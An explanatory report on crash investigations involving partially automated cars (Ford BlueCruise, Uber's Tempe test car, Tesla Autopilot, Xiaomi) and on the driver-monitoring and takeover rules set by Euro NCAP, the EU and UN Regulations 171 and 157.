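None of the drivers in these studies had permission to stop watching, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about Level 3. But it suggests that the limit a car enforces affects drivers more than the limit in its manual, and that some people will exceed both. If drivers of Ford's hands-free cars learn that they can look away for five seconds before the camera system reacts, some will start looking away for nearly that long.

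## What crash investigations found about inattentive supervisors

Studies of everyday driving record thousands of lapses and hardly any crashes. Crash investigators work backwards from a crash, using data stored in the car, camera images, phone records, measurements of the road and interviews. With good data they can show where a driver was looking in each of the last few seconds, and they usually find several causes that had to coincide for the crash to happen.

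Crash investigations cannot show how risky a lapse is, because they rarely cover the times when the same lapse did no harm. Even if only one in ten million long glances at a phone ended in a crash, investigators would find a long glance at a phone before every one of those crashes.

### San Antonio: glances that reset the timer

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a man was driving his Ford Mustang Mach-E home to Houston on a three-lane motorway, using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. A Honda had stopped in the centre lane. Its driver was very drunk, but nobody could establish why he had stopped. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver.

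According to the NTSB, the camera system recorded where the Ford driver looked in the last five seconds. He looked at the navigation screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each of these glances he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, a total of one second.

None of his glances at the screen exceeded the two-second guideline for in-car devices, and none came near Ford's five-second limit. The camera system rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert in those five seconds. Ford had designed the timer to restart whenever the camera detected the driver looking at the road, even for 0.2 seconds. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2 seconds, watching the road only 4% of the time without setting off an alert.

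The system had sounded two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each meant that he had looked away continuously for at least five seconds, and possibly for eight. The NTSB adds these periods to the final four seconds and concludes that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Some of that time fell before the last 30 seconds, since the look away that set off the first alert must have begun at least 34 seconds before impact. But the total also leaves out any shorter glances away between the alerts, which the surviving data do not show.

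When the second alert sounded, the Honda was already in view, about 270 metres ahead. The alert was a prompt to look up, but it could not warn of the Honda, because the car had not detected it.

The Honda was in clear view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds. The driver could have stopped in time by braking firmly at any point in the first nine and a half seconds. He had less time than that to recognise the danger, because a distant car at night looks much the same whether it is moving or not. The main cue is how fast its image grows. By a common estimate, people notice the growth once it reaches about 0.003 radians per second. For a car as wide as the Honda, approached at the driver's speed, this happens about 460 feet away, or 4.2 seconds before impact. A driver who relied on that cue alone would have had less than two seconds to start braking.

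An attentive driver had other cues, including street lighting and probably at least some of the Honda's own lights. Moments earlier, a woman driving a Chevrolet manually at an estimated 65 to 70 mph had come upon the Honda and changed lanes in time. The NTSB concluded that the Ford driver also had an adequate opportunity to see the hazard and at least begin to avoid it.

His glances at the road were too short for that. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people who briefly viewed road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one.

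The driver had bought the car new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and understood how BlueCruise worked, so inexperience does not explain the crash. The NTSB attributed his distraction to overreliance on the automation, and the alerts and his glances make that a reasonable inference. But people also look at navigation screens when they drive manually, and the data cannot show how often he would have looked at his without BlueCruise.

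### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the road

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Hyundai at 72 mph in roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The Hyundai's driver had stopped in the left lane to help a man whose Toyota had broken down, and both men died.

The camera system recorded with high confidence that the Ford driver was looking at the road for all of the last five seconds before impact. However, the one image it saved, two seconds before impact, shows her left hand holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators put a test driver in the same position in another Mach-E. Whenever he looked at a phone held there, the system recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

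The driver was probably using a phone, but the investigators could not prove it. Her phone records show no call or text at the time, and the investigators had no access to the phone to check for other uses. They estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis. Someone that drunk might have failed to react even while watching the road, so the effect of the alcohol cannot be separated from that of the phone on this evidence.

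Her speed also left her less time to react. The road curved, so the Hyundai was in view for about 160 metres, or five seconds at the speed she was travelling. To stop in time with firm braking, she would have had less than three seconds to start braking, compared with about six and a half at 45 mph.

Another car may have blocked her view for part of that time. Its driver, just ahead of her, swerved around the stopped vehicles, then lost control and hit the roadside barriers. Nobody knows how attentive that driver was or how fast the car was going, but avoiding the Hyundai was evidently harder than avoiding the Honda in San Antonio.

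Ford's camera allowed a driver to look away for five seconds at a time, which could have been the entire time the Hyundai was in view. In San Antonio, one such look would have left plenty of time to stop, and the danger came from looking away repeatedly. The limit on a single glance therefore has to be short enough for places like the Philadelphia curve, and the total time spent looking away needs a limit too.

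The car's sensors detected the stationary Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact and requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. BlueCruise also let the driver speed through the roadworks without her hands on the wheel. Ford's function for adjusting the cruising speed to the limit was optional, and drivers could set it to allow 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB named this as a contributing cause.

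### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB cannot compel anyone to act. It recommended that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), require better driver monitoring in new Level 2 cars, and that Ford improve its own. In both cases, the NTSB wants systems that add up short glances away from the road over a longer period, as Europe's car-rating programme already does, and that can detect whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it. It also wants Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit while using it.

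Other recommendations concern missing evidence. In San Antonio, the module meant to save the car's sensor data recorded nothing about the crash. Ford learned of that crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the investigators. The NTSB wants cars to record what their automation was doing and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. It had asked for better recording in 2017 and judged the government's response unacceptable. Nobody can calculate the crash rate of supervised automation until manufacturers reliably learn of crashes.

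Better emergency braking would make the outcome depend less on the driver. A US rule that will apply to most new cars from September 2029 requires them, even at night, to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph and to start braking for one at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that if a car that just meets the 62 mph requirement starts braking at the same distance from the obstacle at 74 mph, it would hit it at about 39 mph. The risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to less than 1%. The rule does not guarantee this, because above 62 mph it does not specify how much the car must slow down.

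### Tempe: a test driver left to catch every error

The Ford drivers were private owners. On 18 March 2018, an Uber employee whose job was to supervise a self-driving test car failed to prevent it from killing Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

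| Time before impact | Software | Test driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision but holds back the brakes for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 s | Still holding back | Looks up |
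| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Gives up control when she steers | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it never predicted her path correctly. Uber also had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the test driver time to take over. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Uber relied on the test driver as the main safeguard in an emergency, but the software gave no alert when the pause began.

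Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on, because the two systems' radars could interfere and their braking commands could conflict. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

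An attentive test driver would probably have had enough time to brake. Herzberg was in clear view when the software first detected her, about 107 metres ahead. At 44 mph, a driver would have had about four seconds to start braking firmly. If understanding the situation and reaching the brake took a second and a half, the driver could safely have looked away for at most about two and a half seconds at that moment, but the test driver looked down for five seconds.

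She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet and that her personal phone was in her bag. But records showed that she had not touched the tablet since reporting a fault 19 minutes earlier, and that her account had been streaming a television programme throughout the drive.

The inward-facing camera also recorded the operator's harmless lapses, and investigators seldom have such a record. She looked down 34% of the time during the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, so there was about a one-in-three chance that she would be looking down when a hazard appeared at a random moment. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where she later hit Herzberg. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for three seconds or more.

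The NTSB mainly blamed the test driver's distraction, but also criticised Uber's supervision of its test drivers. Uber required them to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. It had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. This driver had driven the route 73 times with the automation on. Uber had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency or developed effective ways to control it.

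Five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of test drivers in each car from two to one, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). A second person might have noticed Herzberg, or seen that the driver was watching television. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and made the Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's own system was driving.

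### Tesla's Autopilot crashes

The first fatal crash with partial automation that the NTSB investigated happened in 2016, when a Tesla drove into the side of a lorry crossing a road in Williston, Florida. NHTSA reconstructed the crash and found that the lorry should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. Autopilot checked for attention by sensing force on the steering wheel, and it detected force for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes it was on.

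Three more Tesla crashes followed. In Culver City, California, in 2018, the vehicle ahead moved aside three or four seconds before impact, leaving a parked fire engine in the Tesla's path. The Tesla was travelling much more slowly than the cars in the other crashes, so its driver needed less time to stop. In Mountain View, California, the same year, the car began to steer out of its lane towards a barrier about six seconds before impact, while the driver was playing a game on his phone. In Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, a lorry crossed the Tesla's path, as in Williston.

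The NTSB attributed all four crashes partly to inattention caused by overreliance on the automation. For Mountain View, it had evidence that the driver was playing a game. In the other three, it inferred that the driver was disengaged because he did not respond to an obvious hazard that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. This inference is weaker than it looks, because some drivers at the Volvo test track saw an obstacle and hit it anyway, expecting the car to act. Without a camera on the driver, investigators cannot easily tell whether he was looking away or waiting for the car to act.

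NHTSA has looked for patterns across many more crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These included 13 fatal crashes. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

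| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

NHTSA could also determine how the driver responded in 135 crashes. In 82% of these, the driver did not brake at all or braked less than a second before impact.

More than half the hazards were visible for at least five seconds, so many of these drivers must have been inattentive for a long time or have expected the car to respond. The table does not show how common such lapses are among Autopilot users, because it leaves out drivers who saw a hazard ten seconds ahead and braked. Crashes where the hazard was visible for a long time will therefore nearly always involve a driver who failed to act.

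A car braking firmly from 70 mph stops in the distance it would otherwise cover in 2.2 seconds. At that speed, a driver who could see the hazard for less than five seconds had less than three seconds to start braking. That applies to up to 46% of the crashes in the table, depending on how fast the cars were going, and in some of them even a two-second glance away from the road would have been too long.

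In another 55 crashes, the drivers seem to have unknowingly switched off Autopilot's steering by turning the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. Forty-three of these crashes happened less than five seconds later. An overseer therefore also has to know which parts of the task the machine is still doing.

Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot in December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA. NHTSA found that drivers had crashed even though they met Tesla's requirements for showing attention. Compared with other makers' systems, Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with few restrictions on its use. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then stopped steering, which may have discouraged them from taking part in driving. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it said that foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

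NHTSA could not reliably calculate a crash rate, so it did not base its conclusion on one. Tesla mostly receives data from crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record.

### A warning that came too late

In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed in China's Anhui province, killing three people. According to the company, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with its driver-assistance system on when it reached roadworks that closed its lane. It warned the driver of an obstacle and began to slow, and the driver took over about a second later. The car hit a concrete barrier two to four seconds after the warning.

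Stopping from 116 km/h takes about 74 metres of firm braking, which the car would otherwise cover in 2.3 seconds. Even with four seconds of warning, the driver would have had to start braking firmly within about 1.7 seconds. Drivers given five seconds of warning in the experiment by Gold and colleagues took longer than 1.7 seconds on average. This driver took over in about a second and still crashed. A driver watching the road might have seen the roadworks before the car did, but Xiaomi's account does not establish how early they were visible.

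### Comparing the cases

| Crash | Driver's lapse | Warning of the hazard | Hazard in view | Causes in the design or operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, 2024 | Looked away for 4 of the last 5 s | None recorded | About 12 s | Brief glances reset the alert timer |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Drunk and probably using a phone | 0.2 s before impact at most | Up to 5 s | Camera could not tell phone from road; system allowed speeding |
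| Tempe, 2018 | Looked down for 5 s | 0.2 s before impact | At least 5.6 s | Software held back the brakes; poor supervision by employer |
| Williston, 2016 | Force on the wheel for 25 s in 37 min | None | At least 7 s | Attention judged only by force on the wheel |
| Anhui, 2025 | Not established | 2 to 4 s before impact | Not established | Warning too late for most drivers |

The length of a lapse alone does not determine whether it is harmless or fatal. The Uber test driver looked down for 26.5 seconds without consequence, but a later glance of five seconds was fatal because someone was crossing the road. A safe limit on single glances therefore depends on how briefly a hazard may be in view. If a driver needs the same second and a half to understand the hazard and reach the brake, a driver on the Philadelphia curve could have looked away for about five seconds at 45 mph, but for little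 more than one second at 72 mph. A fixed limit that ignores speed and visibility will be too strict in some places and too lax in others.

Even that calculation assumes the person acts as soon as they look up. Lee and colleagues found that drivers supervising automation responded to hazards up to a second later than manual drivers, which would use up most of the allowance at 72 mph. The NTSB's statement that an attentive driver had time to respond is most convincing for San Antonio and Tempe, where there were several seconds to spare, and least convincing for Philadelphia, given the car's speed.

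Ford and Uber each relied on a person to act when they knew the machine might not. Uber at least told its test drivers to intervene in emergencies. In its manual, Ford warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not say that above 65 mph it would not slow down for a stationary vehicle.

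## Cameras and alerts that check whether a driver is watching

Ford's system rated the San Antonio driver attentive because its timer restarted whenever he glanced at the road. Every driver monitoring system has a rule like this, and regulators now set parts of it.

### From sensor to alert

The simplest systems use a sensor to measure the small forces that the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. The car reminds the driver if the sensor detects no force for a set time. The sensor may miss a hand resting lightly on the wheel, and it can't detect whether a driver with a firm grip is reading a phone.

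Camera systems usually light the driver's face with infrared so they also work at night. Software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing and assigns each look to a zone, such as the windscreen, a mirror or the central screen. A timer runs while the driver is looking away from the zones that count as watching the road. When the timer reaches its limit, the car alerts the driver.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, calls it an "owl" movement when a driver turns their head and a "lizard" movement when they move mainly their eyes. A system that tracks only the head will miss a driver who faces forward but looks down at a phone. To earn points under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), a system must work for drivers aged 16 to 80, for all skin tones, for eyelids that open only 6 mm, and in anything from bright daylight to near darkness. If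 very dark sunglasses stop the system from working, the car must tell the driver within 10 seconds.

If the driver ignores the first alert, the car escalates. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the latest permitted time for each step in Level 2 cars. UNECE is the UN commission whose vehicle rules apply in Europe and many other countries, though not in the United States. The steps for a driver who keeps looking away at more than 10 km/h are:

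| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do by then |
|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more insistently, with sound or vibration |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take back control of the steering |
| 18 s | Start bringing itself to a safe stop |

At 120 km/h, the car would travel 167 metres before the first request and 600 metres before it had to begin stopping. The regulation also covers drivers who let go of the wheel. In its original version, the car has 5 seconds to ask them to hold it again, or 10 if they are watching the road. It must add sound or vibration within another 10 seconds.

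The last step is a lockout, which stops the driver from using the automation again during the trip. The UN rule requires a lockout at least for drivers whose inattention has made the car start an emergency stop more than once. A driver who looks up after 17 seconds each time would never trigger this minimum lockout. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives extra points for a stricter version, which locks the driver out after three distractions within 30 minutes.

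### How the timer defines permitted inattention

A timer for single looks needs two numbers: the longest look away that it allows (L), and how long the driver must then look at the road to restart it (R). A driver who uses the whole allowance every time can look away for this share of the trip without an alert:

L / (L + R)

If a system lets the driver look away for 5 seconds and restarts the timer after a 0.2-second look at the road, as Ford's does, the driver can look away 96% of the time without an alert. Cutting the limit to 3 seconds reduces this share only to 94%. Keeping the 5-second limit but requiring a 2-second look at the road reduces it to 71%, and making both changes reduces it to 60%. The restart rule therefore has more effect than the limit on how much the driver watches the road, but the limit determines how long a hazard can go unseen at a stretch.

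Official limits differ in both strictness and purpose:

| Rule | Force | One long look | Repeated looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guideline on in-car devices | Voluntary | 2 s | 12 s in total for one task |
| European star rating | Earns points | 3 to 4 s | 10 s in total within 30 s, or another method |
| EU distraction-warning rule | Mandatory | 3.5 s from 50 km/h, 6 s from 20 km/h | No number |
| UN rule for Level 2 cars | Mandatory for approval | 5 s | Maker must have a strategy, but no number |

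The US guideline is a standard for designing screens and menus, and cars don't need a timer to enforce it. The 10-second Euro NCAP count restarts only after the driver has looked at the road for long enough to understand the situation. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) leaves it to the manufacturer to declare how long that is.

The EU rule applied to new models from July 2024 and to all new vehicles from 7 July 2026, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law. The UN has since adopted a regulation based on it, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025) records. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), a look counts only if it falls more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level and outside the windscreen, the windows and a margin around them. Looking at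 a phone in the lap therefore counts, but looking at one held up in front of the windscreen or taking a long look out of a side window does not, although Euro NCAP tests for all three.

The EU limit on how long a driver may look down drops once, from 6 seconds to 3.5 seconds, at 50 km/h. A driver may therefore travel 82 metres while looking down at 49 km/h, but only 49 metres at 50 km/h. At 130 km/h the limit is still 3.5 seconds, during which the car travels 126 metres.

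### One driver under two rules

Suppose a driver using partial automation repeatedly reads a phone in their lap for 2.5 seconds, then looks at the road for half a second. They are watching the road a sixth of the time.

Under Euro NCAP's rule, the fourth look at the phone brings the total to 10 seconds, and the car should issue a warning 11.5 seconds after the driver first looked down, assuming that a half-second look back at the road is too short to restart the count. Under the UN rule, no single look comes near 5 seconds, and each half-second look back exceeds the 0.2-second minimum for counting the driver as attentive again. The manufacturer must do something about repeated short looks, but the number that triggers a warning might vary from four in one car to forty in another.

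Researchers have not settled on a number either. A review for the European Commission found only one published threshold for total time with eyes off the road. It comes from a 2006 study by Klauer and colleagues, and is exceeded when a driver looks away for more than two seconds in any six-second period. This driver would exceed it during the first look away.

The two rules also treat a single 4.5-second look away from the road differently. Euro NCAP's limit for ordinary driving is at most 4 seconds, while the UN rule requires no alert until 5. But Euro NCAP lets manufacturers relax a 3-second limit to as much as 4.5 seconds when the car is steering and controlling its speed. Under the EU rule, a car may similarly switch off its distraction warning while a Level 2 system with its own suitable monitoring is on, so a driver who would get a warning after 3.5 seconds when driving manually could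 have 5 seconds with automation.

The case for the longer limit is that the car is already keeping its lane and its distance, so a lapse is less likely to end in a crash. It would also mean fewer alerts on quiet roads. However, the longer limit works poorly when the automation fails without warning. The delay that Lee and colleagues found in drivers supervising automation is a reason to give them less time to look away.

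Euro NCAP requires the car to return from the relaxed limit to the stricter one in at least one demanding situation, such as when pedestrians are nearby or a vehicle is less than about three seconds ahead. This protects the driver only from hazards the car detects. If its sensors miss a stopped car, the relaxed limit stays in force.

### Whether alerts change behaviour

Alerts shorten long lapses. At the Volvo test track, drivers' longest glances away from the road disappeared in the second experiment, which added reminders and clearer instructions.

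Mueller and colleagues at IIHS followed Tesla drivers for a month and found that they came to treat an alert as a cue to touch the wheel and carry on with what they were doing. In an IIHS trial around Boston, Volvo's reminders to hold the wheel didn't stop drivers from doing other things either.

If drivers learn to use the whole allowance, the limit has a direct effect on how many hazards they miss. Suppose a driver always looks away until the alert sounds, watches the road for two seconds, and then looks away again. A hazard appears at a random moment and leaves s seconds in which the driver must look up to have time to respond. They will look up too late in this share of cases:

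(L − s) / (L + 2)

The stopped lorry in the earlier example left the driver about 3.5 seconds. The driver would look up too late 21% of the time with a 5-second limit and never with a 3.5-second limit. If the hazard leaves only one second, as on the Philadelphia curve at 72 mph, the driver would look up too late 57% of the time with the 5-second limit and 45% with the 3.5-second limit. Shortening the limit removes the danger from hazards that are visible early but reduces the danger from those that appear late much less. The formula also assumes that the driver recognises the hazard as soon as they look up.

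Cameras have an advantage over torque sensors because they measure where the driver is looking. The Volvo experiments showed that a hand on the wheel is a poor substitute. Euro NCAP gives no points for monitoring the hands with torque alone. IIHS goes further in its ratings of partial automation. To earn a good rating, a car must monitor both the driver's gaze and their hands, and escalate its alerts quickly. In its first ratings, published in March 2024, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor and none good. Those ratings assess design, so they do not show how many crashes better monitoring would prevent.

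Some drivers deliberately fool the monitoring, which is possible with both kinds of sensor. A torque sensor does not distinguish a driver's hand from anything else applying force, and a camera can register a driver as watching the road when they are looking at something in front of the windscreen. Lockouts also fail to deter some drivers, such as the repeat offender in the Tesla study.

### What gaze cannot reveal

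The UN regulation acknowledges that driver monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the road. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), from the European road safety group ETSC, objects to hands-free driving mainly because the chief safeguard is a check that the driver is looking ahead, which does not show that they are ready to act.

The Volvo experiments support the objection, because a gaze timer would not have alerted most of the drivers who crashed. A camera cannot detect a driver's belief that the car is about to brake, and better gaze tracking would not change that, though it would still catch the many drivers who are looking at something else.

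Euro NCAP counts an eye closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep and one of three seconds as sleep. It considers a driver unresponsive if their eyes stay closed for six seconds, or if they do not look back at the road within three seconds of a distraction warning. To earn points for its response, the car must start an emergency manoeuvre within the next five seconds. If a driver stared at their lap, the car would start the manoeuvre after about 12 seconds, compared with as many as 18 under the UN rule.

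Alcohol is harder to detect. Euro NCAP gives only two of its 25 driver-monitoring points for recognising impairment from causes such as alcohol or drugs, and it sets no detailed requirements for the warning. A system that couldn't detect that the driver in Philadelphia was drunk could still score 23 points.

### False alarms, annoyance and privacy

A monitoring system can raise many false alarms even if it rarely makes mistakes, because drivers look around so often. If a driver makes 200 legitimate glances an hour at mirrors and dials, and the system misjudges one in 100, it produces two false alarms an hour. If the driver really exceeds the limit once an hour, two out of three alerts are false, and the driver has good reason to stop taking them seriously. Tightening the limit catches more real lapses but makes false alarms more likely.

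The EU rule requires manufacturers to minimise false alarms but sets no maximum rate. Euro NCAP's test drivers note irrelevant alerts while driving on public roads, and the organisation can withhold points if a feature is seriously unacceptable to drivers. This gives manufacturers a reason to make alerts accurate, and perhaps less frequent.

The EU rule requires that drivers be able to turn off the warning or the whole system, although it comes back on whenever they start the car. But the UN regulation does not let a Level 2 system operate unless it can monitor the driver. Someone who objects to the monitoring can still drive manually.

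Euro NCAP offers manufacturers another way to reduce annoyance. It awards half the points for most kinds of distraction if the car responds by, for example, issuing collision warnings or braking at least 0.2 seconds earlier. The change must take effect within one second of the driver looking away. A car that does this may stop issuing distraction warnings for the rest of a journey once the driver has acknowledged the first. But 0.2 seconds is only 6.7 metres at 120 km/h, and reacting earlier does not help if the sensors miss the hazard.

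These systems also raise privacy concerns because they point a camera at the driver's face for the whole trip. The EU rule forbids them to identify the driver from biometric data. They may continuously record and keep only the data they need to function, and must process it in a closed loop. These limits address much of the privacy concern, but they also restrict what investigators can learn. The NTSB relied on stored gaze data to reconstruct the Ford crashes. Keeping a short recording only after a serious crash would give investigators most of what they need without storing data from ordinary trips.

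### Looser on hands, stricter on eyes

Since 2025, European rules have put less weight on whether drivers keep their hands on the wheel and more on whether they watch the road. Driver monitoring was worth two points in Euro NCAP's ratings before 2026 and is now worth 25, according to Auto Express. Cars that offer partial automation can earn those points only if they also score at least half marks for monitoring the driver while the automation is on.

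The UN has relaxed its requirement that drivers keep their hands on the wheel. Under the first set of amendments to Regulation 171, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), cars don't have to ask the driver to hold the wheel in some circumstances. A second set, adopted in June 2026 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), allows more manoeuvres that the car starts by itself. ETSC reports that drivers may keep their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways.

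When delegates discussed the second set, China asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). The chair of the drafting group replied that each stage added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. Norway welcomed the improved driver monitoring but worried that hands-free driving was bringing these systems too close to automated ones. A further proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would extend hands-free driving to some roads that resemble motorways. It would also count a look at the dashboard as attention to driving for no more than three seconds.

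Tesla has also loosened its position on whether drivers must watch the road. In December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that the latest version of its supervised self-driving software would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Texting while driving is still illegal in nearly every US state. Euro NCAP makes a similar but much smaller allowance for quiet conditions, and still expects an alert for phone use. Both approaches depend on the car to detect when the road is quiet enough, and a driver who is typing would have difficulty noticing an error.

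## Laws that let a driver stop watching

Whether a driver may legally text at the wheel depends on how much of the driving the car does. Under the UN rules for Level 2 cars, published on EUR-Lex, a driver may disengage only with an automated driving system, because only such a system can handle every situation that can reasonably be expected within its limits. German law makes the same distinction. According to a Deutscher Bundestag evaluation, turning away from the road in a car with only driver assistance can still count as negligence.

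Whether a driver may look away depends on both vehicle regulations, which determine what the car must do, and national traffic law, which determines what the person in the driving seat may do. For Level 3, the main vehicle regulation is the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which an amendment raised to 130 km/h two years later.

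### From activation to takeover request

The driver must switch the system on deliberately, and it may start only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. The car must have passed its self-check, its data recorder must be working, and the weather must be suitable. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Normally, if any of these conditions is no longer met, the car must immediately ask the driver to take over.

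A car can easily check whether the driver is present. It must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt.

The car may treat the driver as available only if at least two separate signs have each shown, within the last 30 seconds, that the driver could take over. The regulation's examples are use of a control reserved for the driver, blinking, eye closure, and conscious movement of the head or body. None of these depends on where the driver is looking, so a driver absorbed in a film would pass by blinking and shifting in the seat, and a drunk driver might also pass.

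If the car cannot confirm two signs that the driver is available to take over, it must immediately give a distinctive warning. If the driver does not react within 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

The request must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. At the same time, the car must suspend any film or game on its built-in screens, though it cannot stop the driver from using a phone or reading a book. Within four seconds, the car must make the request more insistent and, if it is moving, add vibration. The car keeps driving in the meantime.

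When a driver takes the wheel after a request to take over, the car may treat this as a takeover only if it confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance because they are looking at the road ahead or at the mirrors. After the handover, the car may not switch to a Level 2 mode. This rules out the confusion that NHTSA found in some Tesla crashes, where only the cruise control was still on.

### One unresponsive driver

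Suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h just after the car has confirmed both signs of availability. If the car uses all the time that the regulation gives it for each warning, the sequence looks like this:

| Time since falling asleep | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | Gives a warning because it has no recent signs of availability | 1,080 m |
| 45 s | Issues a takeover request and suspends the film | 1,630 m |
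| 49 s | Makes the request more insistent and adds vibration | 1,770 m |
| 55 s | May begin the minimal risk manoeuvre | 1,990 m |
| 64 s | Has stopped, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | 2,150 m |

The first three times are deadlines, so a car that recognises closed eyes may act much sooner. The fourth is a minimum, because the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, and the regulation sets no maximum. A cautious manufacturer could therefore design the car to stop in well under a minute, while another manufacturer's car could take longer than the table shows.

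A Level 2 car must begin stopping within 18 seconds if its driver keeps looking away. Level 3 allows a longer sequence, which makes sense only if the car can handle whatever happens in the two kilometres it travels during that time, because nobody else is watching the road.

During the manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights. It should brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, except in brief jolts to rouse the driver or after a severe failure. It must stop in the safest place it can reach. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there, but a slower one may stop in its own lane. The driver can take over at any point before the car stops. After the manoeuvre, the system switches off, and the driver must restart the car to use it again.

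### What the ten seconds are for

The driver can count on having 10 seconds to take over only when the car can keep driving safely while it waits. This is the case for events known in advance, such as reaching the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway. The car must then ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the exit if the driver ignores the request.

For unexpected events, such as roadworks or a load falling off a lorry, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, which may be much less than 10 seconds away. At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds, but the regulation requires a forward sensor range of only 150 metres, which the car covers in 4.2 seconds.

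The regulation therefore requires the car to be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or in front of a blocked lane, at any speed at which the system operates. At 5 metres per second squared, the braking rate used to set the required sensor range, a car travelling at 130 km/h needs 130 metres to stop. That leaves it about half a second to start braking after an obstacle comes within that range. Ford's Level 2 system, by contrast, relied on the driver to avoid stationary vehicles at motorway speeds.

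A few drivers need longer than 10 seconds to take over. When that happens, the car usually begins to stop, which is far less dangerous than reaching an obstacle with nobody in control.

After a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the car may begin to stop immediately instead of giving the driver 10 seconds to take over. It may no longer meet the regulation's other requirements, and is required only to aim for a safe handover. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures it will treat this way.

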